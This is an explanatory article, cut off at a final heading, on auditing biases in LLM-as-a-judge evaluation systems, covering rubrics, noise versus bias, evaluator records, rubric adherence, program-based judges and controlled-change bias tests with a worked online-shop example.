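# Auditing the Biases of AI-Based Evaluation Systems

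## Automated evaluators and what it means to audit one

An automated evaluator grades work, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary, a computer program or a student's essay, without a person reading each piece. Most current evaluators rely on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model receives the work and grading instructions, then returns a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". These evaluators make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are systematic. For example, an evaluator may score long answers above short ones regardless of what they contain. An audit is a documented test of an evaluator, with results that others can check and that can lead to changes in the evaluator.

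Some grading needs no language model. A few lines of code can mark a maths question that has one numerical answer. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, likens open-ended work to a philosophy PhD examination, where the examiners have no single correct answer to check against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested chatbots mostly on questions with no answer key. They considered older automatic measures, which score a text by its similarity to a prepared answer, ineffective for such questions. People can do the grading, but Google Cloud's documentation page *Prompting for judge model customization* describes human judging as expensive and time-consuming. The expense and time increase with volume. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes the monitoring of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools that handles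 millions of messages from teachers and students each month.

### The parts of an evaluator and the forms of its verdicts

Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant, and the shop's policy lets customers return an unused item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. The staff want to know how often the assistant explains this correctly, but they cannot read every conversation, so they build an evaluator with four parts: a judge model, a rubric, reference material and a procedure. The judge model is the language model that reads each answer and gives a verdict. The rubric is the set of criteria it is to apply: the answer gives the right deadline, mentions that the item must be unused, explains how to start a return and stays polite. The reference material consists of the policy page and, for the most common questions, reference answers, which the judge model is to treat as correct.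 Under the procedure, the judge model reads each answer once, an answer passes if it meets every criterion, and the staff look at the share of passes each Monday.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes an evaluator as a function. Its inputs are the item, the criteria, the type of comparison and an optional reference. Its output is a result, which can also include an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The explanation is part of the appeal, since a shop manager can read why an answer failed, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

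The simplest verdict is a score for one item, such as 7 out of 10. Another is a choice between two items, sometimes with a tie allowed, which the shop could use to compare its current assistant with a new version. Pairwise choices can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten versions of the assistant to 190 for twenty. Single scores scale better, though Zheng and colleagues warn that they are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

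The shop's own evaluator marks each criterion on a checklist yes or no, then uses a rule to combine the results. A checklist shows where an answer fell short, but it depends heavily on whoever wrote it, because an answer can violate a requirement that nobody thought to include and still pass.

Developers use these verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Chehbouni and colleagues also list training signals and data labels as uses, and they examine safety work separately. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends a fast, cheap judge model for daily checks of new code and a more powerful one for final release tests. AI judges can also evaluate people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* discusses scoring essays and ranking job applicants' CVs, and warns that how a person poses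 the question can change the result. The harm a bias does depends on the use, so a bias that misplaces a model in a benchmark ranking can shape the next model if the verdicts are used in training.

### Why the judge model is not the whole evaluator

An audit of an automated evaluator should cover the judge model's instructions and any reference material as well as the model itself, because changing these can change the error rate even when the model stays the same. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both possible orders, for a total of 20 judgements. With the ordinary instructions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When the researchers first had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then supplied that solution as a reference answer, the failures fell to 3.

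Rubrics vary just as much, often under the same name. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how research teams had used SummEval, a benchmark of summaries that people had graded for fluency and other qualities. The original human graders scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition that concerned the quality of individual sentences. One later team gave its judge model a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another asked which summary was more fluent, without defining fluency. The teams had built different evaluators, though they all reported results for "fluency".

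Epstein tested how the judging procedure affects outcomes, using 378 player actions from nine runs of a refereed simulation game. In the game, a player states the odds of success, the referee turns them into a target number, and a 20-sided die settles the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed how the referee set the target. Running a judge model a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number alone. Swapping one company's model for another's added only about 3 percentage points, a gap that nine games are too few to confirm. As Epstein acknowledges, it is not known whether the grading of essays or chatbot answers behaves the same way. Still, the result calls into question the usual practice, which Epstein also describes, of covering the judge in one sentence of a published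 evaluation, with the model's name and perhaps a setting or two.

An audit tests one combination of judge model, rubric, supplied material and procedure. If the shop's staff move to a newer judge model or reword a criterion, they have a different evaluator, and last month's audit may no longer apply.

### Bias and noise

Suppose experienced staff at the shop agree that one of the assistant's answers deserves 6 out of 10. Evaluator A grades that answer five times and gives it 4, 8, 5, 7 and 6. Evaluator B gives it 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8. A's scores average 6 but vary widely. This variation is noise, the differences among verdicts when the same evaluator grades the same work repeatedly under the same conditions. B's scores are close together but average 8. The answer opens with two warm paragraphs that contain nothing about returns, and when the staff delete them, B's average drops to 6. So B has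 a bias, an error that pushes verdicts in a consistent direction for a reason unrelated to the quality being measured.

A little algebra shows why repetition cures one problem and leaves the other alone. Write each score as

score = q + b + e

where q is the quality that the evaluator should measure, b is the bias and e is the noise, which differs from run to run and averages zero. The average of n independent runs is q + b plus the average of the noise terms, and the typical size of that last part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bias b does not shrink. B's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so an average over 100 runs would usually land within about 0.1 of 8. The staff would have a very precise figure that is two points too high.

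Majority voting can make an evaluator's errors more frequent. Suppose an evaluator passes a certain wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. If the staff run it five times independently and take the majority verdict, the wrong answer passes about 94 per cent of the time. The vote also removes most of the occasional correct verdicts, which were the only visible sign of a problem.

Measurement science distinguishes between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent verdicts are across repeats, judges and rewordings. Validity is how well a score measures what its owners say it measures. Drawing on the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues tie random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. They find that research on judge models has focused mostly on reliability. This focus is understandable because anyone can run an evaluator twice, while testing validity requires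 some independent idea of the right verdict.

A reliability test that records only a judge model's verdicts can miss instability in its reasoning. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested judge models that checked whether AI tools for human-resources work had followed their instructions. The yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but for instructions that involved counting, the stability of the reasoning fell to about 19 per cent because the models made up numbers.

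Validity can fail even when the rubric is sensible. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measure how much a judge model's ratings on the rubric's criteria explain its overall verdict, and find that judges depart from the rubric. Chehbouni and colleagues add that judge models often mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. In the shop's case, this would mean that an answer gets credit for a correct deadline because it is polite.

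The standard way to check an automated evaluator's validity is to compare its scores with human judgement. But Chehbouni and colleagues point out that human graders often work from vague instructions and interpret them differently. If the human scores are poor, agreement with them is weak evidence that the evaluator is valid.

### Explicit, auditable and revisable

To be accountable, an evaluator must be explicit, auditable and revisable. It is explicit if its owners have written down everything that affects a verdict, including the exact judge model, the full rubric, the reference material and the rule that turns the output into a score. It is auditable if someone other than its builders can run it on new examples and compare the results with what the builders reported. It is revisable if its owners respond to a fault by changing the evaluator and then testing the change. That test is easy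 to skip. Suppose the shop's staff learn that friendly but vague answers pass too often and add a strict line to the rubric. They need another test to find out whether the new line fixes the fault or starts failing correct answers that are merely short.

Russell describes a real revision. False alarms had come to make up most of the flags from MagicSchool's evaluators and were taking up analysts' time. The team softened the rubrics, chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and flagged an item only when several repeated runs all failed it. It then retested all 21 evaluators on two artificial sets of cases. One measured how often the evaluators raised a flag, and the other held egregious failures that they had to catch. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6 to 49 per cent, and the evaluators still caught every egregious failure in the set. The second set matters because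 softer rubrics could have cut false alarms by missing more real failures. But it covers only egregious failures, so the evaluators may now miss milder ones more often.

### From the first study to current practice

Zheng and colleagues established the method in 2023 and named its first biases. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level graders, mostly graduate students, on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85 per cent of the time and the humans agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time, where random choice would have given 50 per cent. Including ties, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent, where random choice would have given 33 per cent. The headline figure of "over 80%" therefore somewhat overstates how well the judge did. The researchers also described position bias (a preference for an answer because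 of its place in the order), verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) and self-enhancement bias, now usually called self-preference (a judge model's tendency to rate its own or related models' outputs above equally good work from others). They had too little data to determine whether self-preference existed.

When a human grader in that study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the grader GPT-4's judgement. The graders called it reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge model can help people judge better. It fits equally well with the idea that a well-worded verdict is persuasive whether or not it is right, so anyone collecting human labels for an audit would do well to hide the evaluator's verdict until the labels are in.

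In later work, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) analysed about 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models. They concluded that simple agreement, the measure most people use to validate a judge, systematically overstates the judge's ability to tell good work from bad because it doesn't correct for chance. The list of biases has also grown, and a 2025 framework from researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM covers 12 types. Their relative importance has shifted too. Soumik tested five judge models in *Judging the Judges* and found that their preference for one formatting style over another far exceeded their position bias.

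Google's October 2026 advice, reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, is typical of what practitioners now recommend. The team first runs the judge several times on the same output and measures how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. The team then compares the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The correction matters because, if 95 of 100 test answers are good, an evaluator that passes everything agrees with the experts 95 per cent of the time but catches no errors. Leniency of this sort is common. The National University of Singapore's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that all 14 models it tested were too agreeable, since they recognised valid work over 96 per cent of the time but were much weaker at catching invalid work.

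The last part of the method is to use several judges. A team can give each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. It can also run at least two different models on the same output and compare their verdicts. Pass rates alone can hide disagreements. In Epstein's experiment, a panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of passes changed by only 8 because the reversals mostly cancelled out. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, because a second judge that makes the same errors as the first adds little information.

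In the invented shop, Google's three parts would catch problems such as an ambiguous criterion, a lenient judge model, or a bias toward friendly openings. They are less suited to catching a mistake in the policy page that the staff attached. Every judge model on the panel would read the same page, and repeated runs would agree. The human experts would notice the error only if they already knew the real policy.

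## Writing the evaluator down so that others can inspect it

An outsider could find the mistake in the policy page by comparing it with the shop's real policy, but only if the staff had kept a copy of the judge model's input. That copy is one entry in the evaluator record, which describes the evaluator in enough detail for another team to run it on new work and question individual verdicts.

| Entry | What to write down | Why it matters |
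|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Exact version, dates of use, settings, and the software that calls it | Providers can change the model behind a name |
| Instructions | The full text, with any examples and the order of the items | One added sentence can change the error rate |
| Rubric | Every criterion and its weight, and how many the model marks at once | Marking several together can lower accuracy |
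| Supplied material | Reference answers, documents and tools, plus anything cut to save space | Outsiders cannot correct a source they cannot see |
| Ties, abstentions and failures | The score that each one receives | Leaving out hard cases can raise the average |
| Combining rule | The steps from marks to a score, and from several judges to one verdict | The same marks can produce different results |
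| Log | Every verdict, with its reason and the evidence for it | Others can recompute the score and check samples |

The judge model entry needs more than a product name. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judge models and listed an identifier and an access date for the closed ones. Some identifiers include a version date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. With others, such as gemini-3.1-pro-preview, the provider can change the model without changing the name. Even with its randomness setting at zero, a model may give different answers to the same question. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) ran two models twice on the same maths problems under identical conditions, and one of them switched between right and wrong on 8 per cent of the questions. A good record therefore can't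 guarantee identical verdicts, but it lets a second team repeat the run and see how much of any difference is noise.

The wording of the instructions matters too, and its effect depends on the model. When Peng and colleagues added an instruction to pass work only if it met a criterion explicitly and completely, the accuracy of one judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose by 11.8 points on records of coding work, while that of another, Kimi K2.6, fell by 9.2. All six models tested also lost accuracy, often by ten points or more, when they marked four or five criteria on a coding record together in one request.

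Research teams also differ in how they handle output from a judge model that their software cannot read. Peng and colleagues assigned a pass or a fail at random, while Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference". Either rule is defensible, but a reader needs to know which one a team used to produce its score.

### How much freedom the judge has

In the refereed game, Epstein compared four judging procedures from wargaming, in which players act out a conflict and a referee decides what each move achieves. In the first, a rulebook alone sets the numbers. It turns a stated 60 per cent chance of success into a target of 9 for a die roll, and adds a bonus to the roll if the player lists more arguments for the action than against it. In the second, a judge model starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them within limits if it gives a written reason. In the third, the judge model sets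 the numbers itself. In the fourth, four judge models each rule freely, and the median of their rulings is used.

In one example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action and roll, sets a target of 12 with no bonus, and the action fails. The players followed a fixed script and the rolls were the same, so every changed outcome came from the referee.

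Judges that could only adjust the rulebook's numbers changed far fewer outcomes on a repeat run than judges that ruled freely. Epstein expected some difference, since a starting number anchors a judge's ruling, but the steadier judges did more than copy the rulebook. Given the same instruction, Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 93 per cent of its rulings and Anthropic's Opus 5 in only 16 per cent, yet 2.9 per cent of Opus's outcomes changed on a repeat run, against 6.1 per cent of Gemini's. Written permission to adjust a number is a poor guide to how often a particular model will do so, so the record needs the log as well as the instructions.

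Most of the panel's reversals cancelled out in the total, so a record that kept only the pass rate would not show them. The panel's rulings also depended on how Epstein combined the judges' views. The first version took the median of the four targets and the median of the four bonuses separately, which could produce a combination that no judge had chosen. The final version converted each judge's numbers into a chance of success and took the median. The two rules gave different targets in 307 of the 378 cases.

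Based on four findings in one exercise, Epstein hypothesizes that a few changed rulings matter more when a conclusion rests on fewer rulings. One of the game's published findings rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every judge's first run, and only one repeat run changed it, in a single game. Another finding rested on 15 rulings, and it changed on the repeat run of every judge that Epstein tested twice.

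The study measures stability but not correctness, and a rulebook is perfectly stable even when it is wrong. The game has no right answers, and no people ruled on the same actions, so nobody can tell whether the judge models improved on the rulebook.

Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation publish an "adjudication statement" with eight items:

1. the procedure, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain;
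2. the judge model's version and settings, and the software that calls it;
3. the text of the rubric and the order of the items;
4. the agreement between judges or, for a single judge, the share of verdicts that change when another developer's model grades the same items;
5. the judge's share of the final score, or of the variation in scores;
6. the size of any human audit, who did it and how often they disagreed with the judge;
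7. the number of graded items behind each main conclusion;
8. the share of verdicts that change when the same judge grades the same items again.

Most of these need only records that a team already has, though the last requires a second run. Epstein filled in the statement for this study and had to leave gaps, because the study did not record exact model versions or randomness settings and had no human audit. Epstein missed these details even while writing about poor records, so a busy product team could miss them too. Epstein also founded the consultancy that built the game and could profit from wider use of these methods, which is another reason for someone independent to repeat the study.

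### When the judge departs from its rubric

Even a fully published rubric misdescribes an evaluator if the judge model departs from it, and Feuer and colleagues found that judge models do. They measured how closely judge models follow a rubric, which they call schematic adherence, by having them compare pairs of answers from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each pair, the judge model compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, rating each criterion, and then gave an overall verdict. If the verdict is based on the rubric, the five ratings should predict it.

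The researchers fitted an equation to each judge model's results:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict as a number, the five f terms are the ratings, each β is the weight that best fits the data, and ε is the part that the ratings leave unexplained. They fitted a second equation that added squares and products of the ratings, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. For each equation they calculated

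R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the verdict that the equation predicts and ō is the average verdict. The larger R² is the adherence score. A score of 1 means that the ratings account for all the variation in the verdicts, and a score of 0 means that they account for none.

| Judge model | Variation in verdicts that the ratings leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
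| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These models are older and mostly small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current judges. The instructions told each judge model to weight the criteria according to the type of question, but the equation uses one set of weights for every question. A judge model that followed the instructions would therefore leave some variation unexplained, so low adherence is a reason to look more closely. High adherence proves little by itself, because a judge model could get a high score by forming one overall impression and giving every criterion a matching mark, without applying the rubric. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria.

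The problem was not visible in the benchmark's published rankings, because the unexplained share fell to zero once the standard method had turned the verdicts into a ranking. Running this test requires the raw ratings and verdicts, which is a good reason to keep them in the log.

Peng and colleagues took a more direct approach and compared judge models with people, one criterion at a time. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with a piece of AI work, one criterion and a human label for whether the work meets that criterion. The work is long, with research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and step-by-step records of coding tasks averaging about 49,400.

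In one example, an AI assistant has a hidden instruction to keep passwords and similar secrets private and never to mention the instruction itself. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant declines and explains that it has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion asks whether the assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant clearly reveals them by mentioning the rule, but the judge model passes the response because the assistant refused to reveal secrets.

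The researchers scored each judge model by averaging the share of satisfied criteria that it passed and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it failed, so a model could not do well by passing everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, at 94.7, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding records, at 89.4. Two groups of people had separately labelled every item, and a final review settled their disagreements. Against the final labels, the groups averaged 94.5 and 90.5, so the best judge models were about as accurate as a group of trained people working alone. This is a strong result, but the researchers had first removed about 6 per cent of the criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to check, and a typical workplace rubric still contains such criteria.

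In most of the remaining errors, judge models either accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or added requirements the criterion did not contain, such as a particular wording. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient and Claude stricter about facts and formatting. If the shop replaced its judge model with another that had the same overall score, different answers could fail under the same rubric.

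### Reasons, evidence and "cannot assess"

The judge model's reason in the secret-key example is useful because it shows that the model mistakenly answered a question about secrets when the criterion was about instructions. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents free software for rubric-based grading that requires the judge model to give a short reason with every verdict. The software sends each criterion to the model in a separate request.

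Separate records can reveal faults that an average hides. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on 100 chatbot conversations. It labelled response length correctly 81 per cent of the time, but it recognised 70 per cent of the answers that were too brief and only 14 per cent of those that were too wordy. A language model had written both the conversations and the reference labels, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

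Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that a language model can produce an explanation after the fact that has little to do with what caused its verdict. A judge model might favour an answer for its length and then praise its accuracy. Asking the model to quote the passage behind each verdict helps, because a reviewer can find the passage in the work and decide whether it supports the verdict. But this checks only whether the verdict is defensible. To find out whether length caused it, someone has to change the answer's length and see whether the verdict changes.

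Autorubric also lets the judge model answer "cannot assess" when the work doesn't contain enough information, so that it need not guess. The team must then decide how to score such answers. When every weight is positive, the software calculates

score = Σ(vᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if the work meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the shop adopts this formula, with a weight of 3 for the right deadline and 1 for each of the other three criteria. An answer meets three criteria, including the deadline, and the judge model cannot assess whether the explanation of how to start a return is adequate. If the software leaves that criterion out, the answer scores 5/5, or 1. If it counts the criterion as zero, the answer scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Autorubric also offers partial credit and an outright fail. A team that switches between these rules can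 move its average without any change in the shop's assistant.

A judge model may never abstain, even when it is allowed to. Epstein let the panel's judges answer "not sure", and none did so in 1,511 rulings. Any confidence under 0.4 would have counted as an abstention, but the lowest reported was 0.56. A team should log how often its judge abstains and test whether it does so on a few cases that nobody could assess. Otherwise, the team may take a lack of abstentions to mean that there were no hard cases.

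Labels can mislead even when no judge model is involved. Adeniji and colleagues audited simple rules that label what AI agents do. These agents are models that work through a task in steps and can use tools. They solved maths problems with a calculator that the researchers had set to return a wrong result 15 per cent of the time. One rule labelled a run as verified if the agent repeated an earlier calculation. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, but the agent used 6 without repeating the calculation and reached the right final answer. The rule recorded no verification, which was correct by its own definition, but a reader would probably conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator. The rule also made the opposite error, labelling runs as verified when agents repeated calculations only because they were stuck in a loop.

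A human reviewer agreed with this label in 67 of 81 runs, or 83 per cent. But most runs contained no checking, so much of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29. Two other people, who labelled a different sample without seeing the automatic labels, agreed with each other no better. Part of the problem, then, is that the meaning of "verified" is unclear, which better code would not fix. The shop has the same problem with "polite" if its staff have never agreed on what the word covers.

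Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing four things with each label: the evidence for it, whether the question applied to that run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction. Accounting for runs that were cut short can change a result substantially. On a chemistry task, one model scored 52 per cent across all runs and 97 per cent on the runs that the server had handled properly. Corrections should be stored beside the original labels, not in place of them, because a later auditor needs both to work out how often the rule was wrong.

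### Judges written as programs

The reasons a judge model gives may not be the real causes of its verdicts, so one alternative is to use an evaluator whose workings people can read. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-4o to write its judging logic as short Python programs, which then scored the answers without using the model again. Their system, PAJAMA, used 52 programs covering structure, relevance, readability, bias, factual accuracy and safety. A program for structure might count paragraphs and linking words such as "therefore", while one for relevance might measure how many words the answer shares with the question. A statistical method estimated each program's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others and weighted its vote accordingly.

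The programs cost about five US cents to write, against an estimated $133 to $300 for a language model's verdicts on each of three datasets, but their verdicts were less accurate as training data. The researchers trained small models on the two sets of verdicts and tested them on new examples from two of the datasets. Models trained on the programs' verdicts scored 73 and 63 per cent, while those trained on language models' verdicts scored 83 and 74 per cent. On a separate set of reasoning questions the gap was much wider, at 46 against 74 per cent in one comparison, though the programs did better on some difficult chat questions.

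*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) narrows the gap with a newer version, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs from ten rubrics. The researchers kept the programs that did best on a small set of labelled examples, and let each one abstain when it gave the two answers almost the same score. The final committees, each with fewer than twenty programs, chose the preferred answer 78.1 per cent of the time across five datasets, against 85.7 per cent for GPT-5, the best judge model in the comparison. Writing the programs cost about $7, whereas having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs of answers would have cost about $364.

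Code works well for features that someone can define exactly, but much of what makes an answer good can't be defined that way. If the shop wrote a program that looks for the phrase "30 days", it would pass an answer that said "we cannot accept returns within 30 days". The staff could add a rule for that sentence, but customers' questions would keep producing sentences that needed new rules. Some of PAJAMA's original programs avoided this difficulty by calling small language models to check facts and safety, though a person reading those programs can see which model made the decision but not why.

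The newer system sends cases to a language model when the programs give conflicting verdicts or have low confidence. With most of the small judge models that Huang and colleagues tried, accuracy peaked when 32 to 42 per cent of cases went to the model. This division is sensible, but it leaves the readable programs with the easier cases, while the verdicts that most need explaining still come from a model.

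Where the programs do decide, an auditor can see what they reward. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers has no effect. Huang and colleagues found that the programs gave extra points for bullet points and numbered lists, and had a coding agent remove these bonuses. To test the change, they added rich formatting to one of two equally good answers. The formatting changed the verdict in 23 per cent of cases before the edit and 14 per cent afterwards, so some bias remained that an auditor might have missed by reading the new code alone.

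## Testing for known biases by changing one feature at a time

The researchers found the formatting bias that remained in those programs by changing only the formatting of an answer. In a controlled-change test like this, the auditor changes one feature that should not matter, keeps the quality of the work the same, and records how often the verdict changes. The test takes little work because nobody has to know the right verdict in advance, but it finds only the biases that someone has thought to look for.

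### The procedure, with a worked example

Suppose the shop's staff suspect that their evaluator is too easy on long answers. They could test this in seven steps.

1. Choose a feature that should not matter. The staff choose length, since nothing in their rubric rewards it.
2. Make pairs that differ only in that feature. They draw 200 of the assistant's answers at random and make a second version of each, with two extra sentences that restate the customer's question.
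3. Check that quality is unchanged. Someone who has not seen the verdicts reads the padded versions and rewrites any in which the new sentences add a fact or make the deadline hard to find.
4. Run the evaluator on both versions. The verdict differs for 40 of the 200 answers, a flip rate of 20 per cent.
5. Count the flips in each direction. Padding turned 33 fails into passes and 7 passes into fails, so it raised the pass rate by 26/200, or 13 points.
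6. Subtract the flips that repetition causes. The staff run the unpadded answers a second time, and 16 verdicts change, 8 in each direction. That is 8 per cent, which leaves an excess flip rate of 12 points.
7. Report an interval. Two hundred answers are only a sample, and another 200 would give somewhat different figures.

For the interval, the staff need to know which answers flipped in which test. Say 34 flipped only when padded, 10 flipped only on repetition and 6 flipped both times. The standard error of the excess is

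SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b is 34, c is 10 and n is 200. This gives about 0.032, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 6 to 18 points. The same formula, with 33 and 7 in place of 34 and 10, puts the rise in the pass rate between 7 and 19 points. If the staff had tested only 50 answers and found the same proportions, the interval for the excess would have been twice as wide and would have just included zero.

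The staff should report both the excess flip rate and the direction of the flips, because each can miss a bias that the other shows. Suppose the evaluator passes a borderline answer half the time, and padding makes it pass every time. The padded and unpadded verdicts then differ in half of all runs, but so do the verdicts from two runs of the unpadded answer, so the excess flip rate is zero. The direction still shows the bias, since every flip is from fail to pass. The direction can miss a change that pushes as many verdicts up as down, because the pass rate stays the same even though many verdicts are wrong.

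The random draw in step 2 also matters. If the staff had padded only answers that failed last week, some would have passed this week through noise alone, and the staff would have wrongly attributed those passes to the padding.

### Four features and the automated tests for them

The same procedure works for most of the biases that researchers have named. What differs is how to make the pairs.

| Feature | The change | What must stay the same |
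|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap the two answers | Both texts, word for word |
| Length | Add sentences that contain nothing new | The facts, and how easy they are to find |
| Formatting | Give the same content as plain paragraphs and with headings and bullet points | The content |
| Claimed authority | Add an invented source to the weaker answer | The reasoning and the conclusion |

Swapping the order is the cleanest change, because it leaves both texts untouched. Claimed authority is the most awkward. A genuine source can make an answer better, so a judge model that gives credit for one is not necessarily biased. The source therefore has to be invented, and it has to support the answer that should lose anyway. (False notes in the material supplied to the judge model are a separate problem.)

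Automated versions of these tests go back to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CALM, the framework from Notre Dame and IBM that covers 12 biases. In CALM, GPT-4o makes the changes under written guidelines. To test for length bias, it expands an answer without going beyond the original content. To test for authority bias, it invents a plausible book for an answer to cite. In one example, two answers correctly work out that a sum is 11, and GPT-4o adds a made-up reference to a basic arithmetic textbook to the less clear one. Other tests add a statement that 90 per cent of people believe one answer is better, attach a famous model's name to an answer or mention that one answer's author loves pasta.

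Ye and colleagues then compute the robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change, and the consistency rate, which is the share that stay the same when the judge model runs again on the same input. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives the excess flip rate. A robustness rate of 0.80 looks poor if the judge model's consistency rate is 0.98, but ordinary if it is 0.82.

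Not all of CALM's 12 entries are biases in the sense of this procedure. "Fallacy oversight", for instance, is a failure to notice bad reasoning behind a correct result, and bad reasoning should affect a judge's verdict. Having a language model make the changes also makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-4o was one of the judges that Ye and colleagues tested, so when it favoured a lengthened answer, it might have been responding to the length or to its own wording.

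The research organisation RAND published a free tool for this work in February 2026. The software, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), generates and runs configurable tests of a judge model together with its rubric. Dev, Sloan and colleagues also cite evidence that simple rubric-based graders do as well as more complex ones, and argue that the field needs reliable graders more than complicated ones.

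### Five judges and their biases

Soumik offers the fullest comparison of biases and remedies. The study used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench that people had already judged, 200 pairs from LLMBar (a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing), and 375 pairs built for controlled-change tests. In most of the built pairs, the two answers were meant to be equally good, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature being tested minus the share for the answer without it. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge chose the answer with the feature every time.

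| Judge model | Preference for formatted text | Preference for longer text | Formatted version chosen, in 30 pairs that people also judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| People | – | – | 57% |

With identical answers in both positions, no judge's preference for a position exceeded 0.04. Formatting had a much larger effect. Four of the five judges chose versions formatted in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, much more often than people did. The human comparison is limited, however, because it rests on two people, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs. The judges' preferences also varied greatly by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose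 markdown for every maths answer, but on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards plain prose. Headings and lists may help a reader follow a calculation, so part of the preference on technical questions could be justified.

Interpreting the length results required two kinds of pair. In 50 pairs, one answer was meant to expand on the other by adding words but no new facts. In another 25, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40 per cent of its length, so the longer version was better. All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88 per cent of those cases. Claude and GPT-4o therefore rewarded extra length when it added content but not when it was filler, whereas Gemini and Llama rewarded it in both cases.

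Making the pairs was error-prone. At first, the markdown version always came in the same position, so Soumik added a mirrored copy of each pair to rule out an effect of order. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. An earlier analysis had identified the longer answer by its position and so exaggerated the length figures. Counting the words in each version would have shown the problem before any judge model ran.

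### Remedies that help one judge and hurt another

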